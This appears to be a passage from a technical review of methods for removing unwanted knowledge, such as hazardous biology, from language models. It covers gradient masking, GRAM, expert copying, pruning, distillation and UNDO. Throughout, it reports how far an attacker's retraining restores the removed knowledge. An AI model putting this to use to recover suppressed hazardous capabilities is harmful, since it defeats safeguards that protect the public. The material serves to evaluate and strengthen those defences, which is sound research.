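|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Biology filtered out | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

The masked model ended up knowing as little biology as an ordinary model does after 1% of its training. It also lost over a third of the training's value in neighbouring subjects. Filtering out biology alone did much less harm there. The filtered models improved in other subjects because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so other articles took the place of the removed ones. (The authors put the cost of masking in other subjects at 5% in one place and 6% in another.)

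A developer might also want the complete model for vetted users such as medical researchers. The strict version failed at this because so few neurons were allowed to learn biology that, even before deletion, it knew only as much of the subject as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. A looser version knew as much as an ordinary model after 70% of its training, and deletion reduced that to 12%.

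GRAM came closer to providing both. Roland and colleagues tested it on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights and treating four story topics as sensitive. With a topic's block switched on, the model did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 95% of the way through training, compared with 96% for a model trained on suitably filtered data. On one switched-off topic, the figure was 61%, compared with 65% for a filtered model that never saw the topic. Both figures are high because any story teaches a model a great deal about other stories, so the filtered model is the fair comparison.

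The same pattern held in an 800-million-weight model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With four blocks, a developer can offer 16 combinations of abilities from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each combination. Switching on several blocks at once did not harm performance.

The gap between wanted and unwanted abilities widened with both GRAM and filtering as Roland and colleagues scaled the models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small set of LoRA weights for each subject, performed about as well as GRAM. GRAM did clearly better only when several subjects were switched on together or when many labels were missing.

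### When unwanted text has no label

A developer who could identify all the unwanted text could leave it out of the training data, but sorting trillions of tokens requires classifiers that use little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant text, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so using it would have removed over 8% of the training data.

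Steered training handles missed text better. In the two-weight example, suppose virology text without a label arrives after the spare weight has reached 1. The model already predicts the term correctly, so training leaves the original weight at zero. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If the spare weight had only reached 0.6, training would split the remaining 0.4 evenly between the two weights, adding 0.2 to the part of the model that stays.

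Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In a 64-million-weight model, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights. With filtering, the leak is 100% by definition, because the model learns from all the text the filter misses.

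Two languages are easier to separate than most subjects because they share few words. Roland and colleagues gave GRAM a harder test by removing half the labels from its real data. On switched-off subjects, the model then did as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the LoRA method. Steering clearly removed more, but the model still kept much of its ability in those subjects.

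Steering's advantage over filtering disappears when the labels are complete. Cloud and colleagues found that filtering resisted retraining best when every unwanted story was labelled, and Shilov and colleagues found that filtering could match their method at forgetting Spanish only if the classifier missed nothing. Steering also reduces general ability somewhat, and Cloud and colleagues found that the loss grew with the amount of text they steered.

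### Relearning the deleted subject

If the remaining weights never learned a subject, retraining has to teach it from scratch. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. For comparison, they retrained an ordinary model that had unlearned biology through RMU.

| Starting model | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
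|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the masked model needed additional training on about two thirds that many tokens, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. RMU's model needed a tenth of the original amount.

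Part of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to recover as the model with only biology filtered out. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which they interpreted as a sign that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

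The earlier version of the method did less well. Cloud and colleagues tested it on a 28-million-weight model, with stories mentioning forests or trees as the unwanted ones. Retraining on 64 such stories undid most of RMU's effect. Their own method resisted retraining no better than RMU, once they allowed for the general loss of ability their method caused. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

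Roland and colleagues retrained their 800-million-weight models on about half a million tokens from each switched-off subject, an amount they chose to represent an attacker with limited means. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while the ability that an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed mostly came back. Roland and colleagues expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data. Shilov and colleagues used a far stronger attack, so the two results don't show which method is more resistant.

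These teams measured prediction error, and none tested whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues consider their models too small for benchmarks of dangerous knowledge to be meaningful, and they expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in a prompt.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Steering from the start requires training a new model, which few developers can afford to do for this purpose. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to move dangerous knowledge out of MoE models that others have already trained. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that the router favours most strongly on dangerous text relative to general text. It then weakens the eight originals and trains the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text can change only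 the copies, while general text runs without the copies and changes only the original experts. This is meant to make the original experts gradually forget the dangerous subject, because nothing in their training reinforces it, and to teach the router to send such text to the copies.

Deleting the copies removed only some of the targeted knowledge. In Intern-S2, one of three models Jin and colleagues tested, it lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%. After correction for guessing, the model kept nearly three quarters of its original score. A light round of RMU on the remaining experts then brought the score down to 29.6%. Putting the copies back raised it to 61.9%, so the copies contained much of the knowledge, but so did the rest of the model until RMU suppressed it there.

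The next table gives scores on the biology questions, where guessing yields 25%. Jin and colleagues trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, filtered to remove the life sciences, to see whether the knowledge would return. The RMU columns give scores for the original model after RMU was applied.

| Model | Original | REX | REX after training | RMU | RMU after training |
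|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

RMU's effect nearly vanished in two of the three models, although the training contained no biology. REX did better, but after correction for guessing, Intern-S2 regained about half of its original biology score and the other two ended with about 30% of theirs. Cybersecurity knowledge returned less, with scores of 27.3% to 34.0% after the same training.

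REX reduced general knowledge more than RMU did. When Jin and colleagues removed biology, MMLU fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points with REX and by 0 to 4.3 points with RMU. They also report a loss of less than 3 points for Qwen3.5, but they measure it from the version with the copies, which had already lost 2.3 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57–75% of the loss, so the damage was mainly to neighbouring subjects, as it was in the Wikipedia model.

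The training test favours REX. Jin and colleagues reattached the copies before the 250 million tokens of training and deleted them afterwards, so the copies could absorb whatever the model relearned about biology. A developer who trains a model further before release can do the same. Someone who downloads the public version has no copies to reattach, so all their training changes the remaining weights. The test therefore does not measure how quickly they could restore the knowledge.

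## Regrowth of pruned abilities after retraining

Jin and colleagues combined expert deletion with unlearning, so the partial return of biology in their models doesn't show how well deletion alone holds up. Lo, Cohen and Barez tested deletion alone in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They deleted the neurons most closely tied to place names in three small language models, retrained them, and tracked where the ability came back.

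### Deleting the neurons for place names

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They first trained each model for three epochs, or passes through the data, on named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The English training set has 14,987 sentences containing 7,140 place names.

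To find the neurons for place names, they used a second collection of text in which each word carries a label for its concept. They scored each neuron by

r = | mean activation on place names − mean activation on other words |.

Each neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activation on place names and on other words. A hypothetical neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, while one that averages 2.0 and 1.9 scores 0.1. A neuron that is much less active on place names than on other words also scores high. The researchers then set the weights of the top-scoring half of all neurons to zero.

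They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of the names a model marks that are right) and recall (R, the share of the real names that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

After pruning, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, giving an F1 of 0.034. The table shows the models' results through retraining on the original task. The place-name column comes from one run, and the other columns are averages of three runs.

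| Stage | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, place names only | DistilGPT2, all names | DistilGPT2, random half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all its accuracy within two epochs of retraining. But pruning its neurons for place names had also left it unable to recognise people or organisations. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the neurons for people's names, overall F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.037, almost the same drop as before. The experiment therefore shows that a whole task can regrow, but gives less evidence about whether one concept can be removed from it.

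Lo and colleagues ran a random control only on DistilGPT2, and its results cast doubt on the idea that the deleted neurons were the important ones. Deleting a random half of the neurons cut F1 by 51%, while deleting the place-name half cut it by 11%. Because recovery was slower after random deletion, they conclude that fast recovery is specific to deleting concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the targeted deletion did less damage, so there was less to recover. Targeted deletion severely damaged DistilBERT, but that model had no random control, so deleting any half of its neurons might have had the same effect.

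### Where the place names came back

After retraining, the team ranked all the neurons again by how strongly they responded to place names. They scored each neuron from 0 to 1 based on its rank and called those above 0.5 salient. The table shows how DistilBERT's salient neurons were divided among its layers, with layer 0 as the input to the first layer.

| Layer | Before deletion | After deletion and retraining |
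|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% |

The peak moved from layer 6 to layer 4, and in DistilGPT2 it moved from layer 6 to layer 5. GPT-2 fit the pattern less well, because its salient neurons were spread fairly evenly after retraining, with the largest share in the last layer.

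Pruning itself accounts for part of this shift. Layers 5 and 6 held 41% of the salient neurons, so they lost the most and had fewer left to count. The concept spread to the middle layers but also remained in layers 5 and 6, where the surviving neurons still responded strongly. In the experiment on people's names, the average score after retraining was 0.87 in layer 6, 0.80 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.76 in layer 3.

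Lo and colleagues also compared what the relearning neurons responded to before and after retraining, using the meanings of the five words that activated each neuron most. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT had responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs they still included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so the neuron had taken on place names while keeping some of its old role.

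They suggest that such neurons were primed to take over because they already handled related words, but they are cautious about the link, since the scores varied widely from neuron to neuron. In the experiment on people's names, the average similarity between a neuron's old and new top words was 0.93 in layer 0 but only 0.04 in layer 6, where the concept was strongest, so priming can't explain much of the relearning there.

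### Whether the ability survived or the network learned it again

An ability can return after pruning for two reasons. Pruning may have missed part of it, such as a backup circuit or a weak version spread over many neurons, which retraining then strengthens. Or pruning may have removed all of it, and the network learns it from scratch from the training data. If the developer pruned for safety, the pruning failed in the first case. In the second, it did all that deletion can do, and an attacker needs as much data to restore the ability as to teach it to any other model that lacks it.

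The final score after retraining is the same whether or not some of the ability survived pruning, so researchers have to compare how quickly the ability returns. They can retrain the pruned model alongside a control network of the same size that never had the ability, and count how much data each needs to reach the same score. If the pruned model needs much less data, some of the ability survived pruning.

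Lo and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on data that taught the deleted task directly, with thousands of labelled place names. The model recovered in two epochs, not much faster than the three it had first needed to learn the task on the same sentences. The study had no control to show whether this recovery was unusually fast, such as a DistilBERT that had never seen the task, pruned by half and then trained for two epochs.

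The relearning speed of a pruned model is better compared with that of a model given the same general training without the unwanted subject than with that of a network with random starting weights. The random network has to learn language as well as the missing ability, so it will be slow for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Shilov and colleagues used the better control when they retrained their masked models on biology. Michaud and colleagues made a looser comparison for their parity networks by allowing too few steps to learn the task from scratch.

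In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two gave almost the same outputs. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had lost its Korean.

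Lee and colleagues next trained the bilingual model and the oracle on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original training. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the oracle took much longer. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern held for a 300-million-weight model that had lost multiplication and division. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they repeated each retraining run at ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery.

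The bilingual model therefore still contained most of what it needed for Korean, although its outputs showed no sign of this. Lee and colleagues removed Korean by further training, without pruning, but a pruned model that scores zero on a subject could also still contain most of what it needs for that subject.

### Pruning as a head start

Many developers want a pruned model to regain as much ability as possible. They prune a large general model, retrain what is left on general text, and get a good small model for less than it would cost to train one from scratch. Most of the evidence on how fast pruned language models recover comes from this kind of work.

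*Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cut LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights. It gave each layer, attention head, neuron and residual dimension a mask that training pushes towards 0 (delete) or 1 (keep). The final shape was set in advance. If the target is 20 heads in a layer and the masks add up to 22, the loss increases by 2λ + 4φ, where λ and φ are penalty coefficients that grow until the count is right. It then trained the remaining weights on up to 50 billion tokens.

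A smaller test with the 1.3-billion-weight model shows how quickly the damage shrinks. Xia and colleagues split a budget of about 5 billion tokens between the two stages in different ways:

| Tokens for choosing what to cut | Tokens for retraining | Perplexity after the cut | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 4.6 billion | 12.99 | 7.46 |
| 0.4 billion | 4.4 billion | 10.29 | 7.32 |
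| 0.8 billion | 4.0 billion | 9.01 | 7.23 |
| 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 8.04 | 7.08 |

The gap between the best and worst cuts fell from 4.95 points before retraining to 0.38 after it. In Llama, random pruning also largely caught up with scored pruning after retraining.

Recovery was uneven across domains. Xia and colleagues estimated how well an ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model would predict each kind of text, and compared the retrained model with that estimate. It did better than the estimate on code from GitHub and much worse on web text. They think pruning preserves more knowledge of small, predictable domains than of large, varied ones. To even out the recovery, they multiplied each domain's share of the training data by e^Δ, where Δ is the amount by which its loss exceeded the estimate, and rescaled the shares to add up to one. This raised the share of one large web collection from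 15% to 49%.

They warn that a domain missing from the retraining text may not recover well, as happened to coding in the ShortOPD experiment.

General knowledge did not come back in Sheared LLaMA either. The 2.7-billion-weight version scored 26.4% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the original scored 46.6%. Other models of about that size scored 25.9% to 27.0%, so the pruned model ended up at the normal level for its size. Its average across all 11 tests was 56.7, slightly above the 55.7 of the best similar-sized model trained from scratch.

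A team at Nvidia had better results with a larger model and more data. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned the 15-billion-weight Nemotron-4 to 8 billion weights and retrained it to match the original's predictions. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, the pruned versions had a loss of 2.05 to 2.16 (a perplexity of about 8), depending on which parts the team had cut. A model of about the same size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95 (a perplexity of about 52) after the same amount of training. The gap shows how much the pruned models had kept from the original.

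The final 8-billion-weight model, Minitron, trained for 94 billion tokens. Nemotron-3, an older Nvidia model of the same size, had trained on 3.8 trillion:

| Test | Original, 15B | Minitron, 8B (pruned) | Nemotron-3, 8B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.6% | 63.8% | 54.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 48.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 35.4% | 31.6% | 20.7% |
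| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 84.6% | 80.7% | 78.5% |

After correction for guessing, Minitron kept 93% of the original's MMLU score. The comparison with Nemotron-3 makes pruning look somewhat better than it is, because the two models learned from different data and the 94 billion tokens used for retraining don't include the 8 trillion used to train the original. Minitron's results are also more hopeful than those of the layer-dropping studies, in which pruned models struggled to regain mathematics. Muralidharan and colleagues found that cutting neurons, attention heads and residual dimensions worked better than cutting layers, but only after some retraining.

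### How long the head start lasts

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more carefully in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it in several ways, and retrained each version on 50 billion more. For every pruned model, they trained two controls of the same shape from random weights, one on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

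| Method | What it removed | Control, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Control, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, by depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, by width | Neurons and residual dimensions | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Neurons and attention heads | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Neurons and residual dimensions | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
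| SparseGPT | Single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Every pruned model beat the control given the same 50 billion tokens by 3.7 to 8.8 points. At this sparsity, the pruned models had clearly kept a large part of what the original learned, rather than relearning all of it. Their advantage over the control shrank with more retraining and with heavier pruning, and it had almost vanished in models that had lost 81% of their weights. A network pruned that heavily recovers about as fast as one that never had the earlier training, so most of its recovery must be new learning.

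Xu and colleagues conclude that models pruned weight by weight keep something that extra training can't replace, while models that lose whole units do not. The accuracy figures support this only loosely. FLAP removes whole units, yet it beat its 250-billion-token control by 1.4 points, a wider margin than either Wanda or SparseGPT had. Dropping layers does look worse, since the depth-pruned model scored 1.8 points below its control.

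These tests measure general ability, and the retraining text was general too, so they can't show how quickly a model pruned to remove a particular subject would regain it. To measure that, the researchers would have to train one control without that subject, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean.

### Recovery after deleting experts

The same question is harder to answer for experts from existing results. *Exploiting the Experts* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi et al., 2025) kept the two most-used of the eight experts in Mixtral-8x7B and fine-tuned the model on labelled examples of the task to be kept. The first row shows accuracy on a set of sentence-classification tasks, and the second shows the overlap between the model's summaries and human ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

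| Task | All experts | Two experts | After random examples | After chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 86.1 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Summarising | 36.7 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

The last column shows the results of retraining on the examples the pruned model was least certain about. In classification, 6,000 of these recovered 69% of the lost performance, while 10,000 random examples recovered 44%. In summarising, 12,000 of them recovered two-thirds, while 20,000 random examples recovered about a third.

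The task that recovered here was the one the developer wanted to keep. Guha Neogi and colleagues did not remove a subject and then try to bring it back, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting experts removes a subject permanently. It does show that the remaining experts can take on work the deleted ones did, as the neurons in DistilBERT could. The closest evidence on whether an unwanted subject can be regrown is still the biology experiment by Jin and colleagues.

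### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If an unwanted ability might survive in a network's weights, one answer is to discard the network. Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning, then train a new network from random weights to match the suppressed model's predictions on the original training text. Those predictions demonstrate the wanted skills but not the unwanted one, and the new network has no old weights in which a trace of the unwanted skill could remain.

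The most reliable of the three unlearning methods tested, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on text from the forget set. In the language experiment, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what random guessing over the model's vocabulary would give, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Retraining still brought Korean back quickly in the suppressed model. In the new network, Korean came back much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as in the model that had never seen it.

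How well the student resists relearning depends on its teacher. In arithmetic, RMU cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 7%, but it also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher scored about 80% on addition and subtraction and only 1% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student.

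Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the old one partway. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. At an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws noise of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.22. The damaged network then learns from the suppressed model until it reaches 95% of its score on the wanted skills.

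UNDO resembles pruning, but it shrinks all the weights a little, whereas pruning sets some to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The more important difference is which model serves as the teacher during retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues wanted to recover every ability, so they retrained their pruned models to imitate the original, which still had them all. A developer who wants to keep a subject out could instead retrain a pruned model on the predictions of a version in which that subject has been suppressed, but neither team tried this.

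To compare settings, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale between the suppressed model and one trained on perfectly filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed),

where P is the score on the unwanted skill after retraining. If retraining brings the suppressed model back to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75.

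Robustness rose with α, and so did the computing needed for repair. In the language experiment the two rose together fairly steadily, so a developer could choose how much computing to use for a given gain in robustness. In the arithmetic experiment, small resets achieved little, and the benefit became clear only at an α of 0.55 or more. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the computing used to train that model. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires a decision on every document. However, UNDO's computing is in addition to that used to train the original model. If a developer already plans to distil a model, unlearning first adds very little computing.

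UNDO gave weaker results on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues applied it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but had to use a mild reset because stronger ones ruined the model. The table shows the model's MMLU score after repair.

| α | MMLU | Share of the original kept, after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 80% |
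| 0.35 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

At the α of 0.6 that worked well in the small models, Gemma lost all its measurable general knowledge. Lee and colleagues used 0.25 instead. At that setting, Gemma resisted retraining better than models that had only gone through unlearning, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair. They retrained Gemma on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training text, while the language and arithmetic models at an α of 0.6 had needed about 35% and 20% of theirs. For Gemma, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, more than four times what Minitron used.
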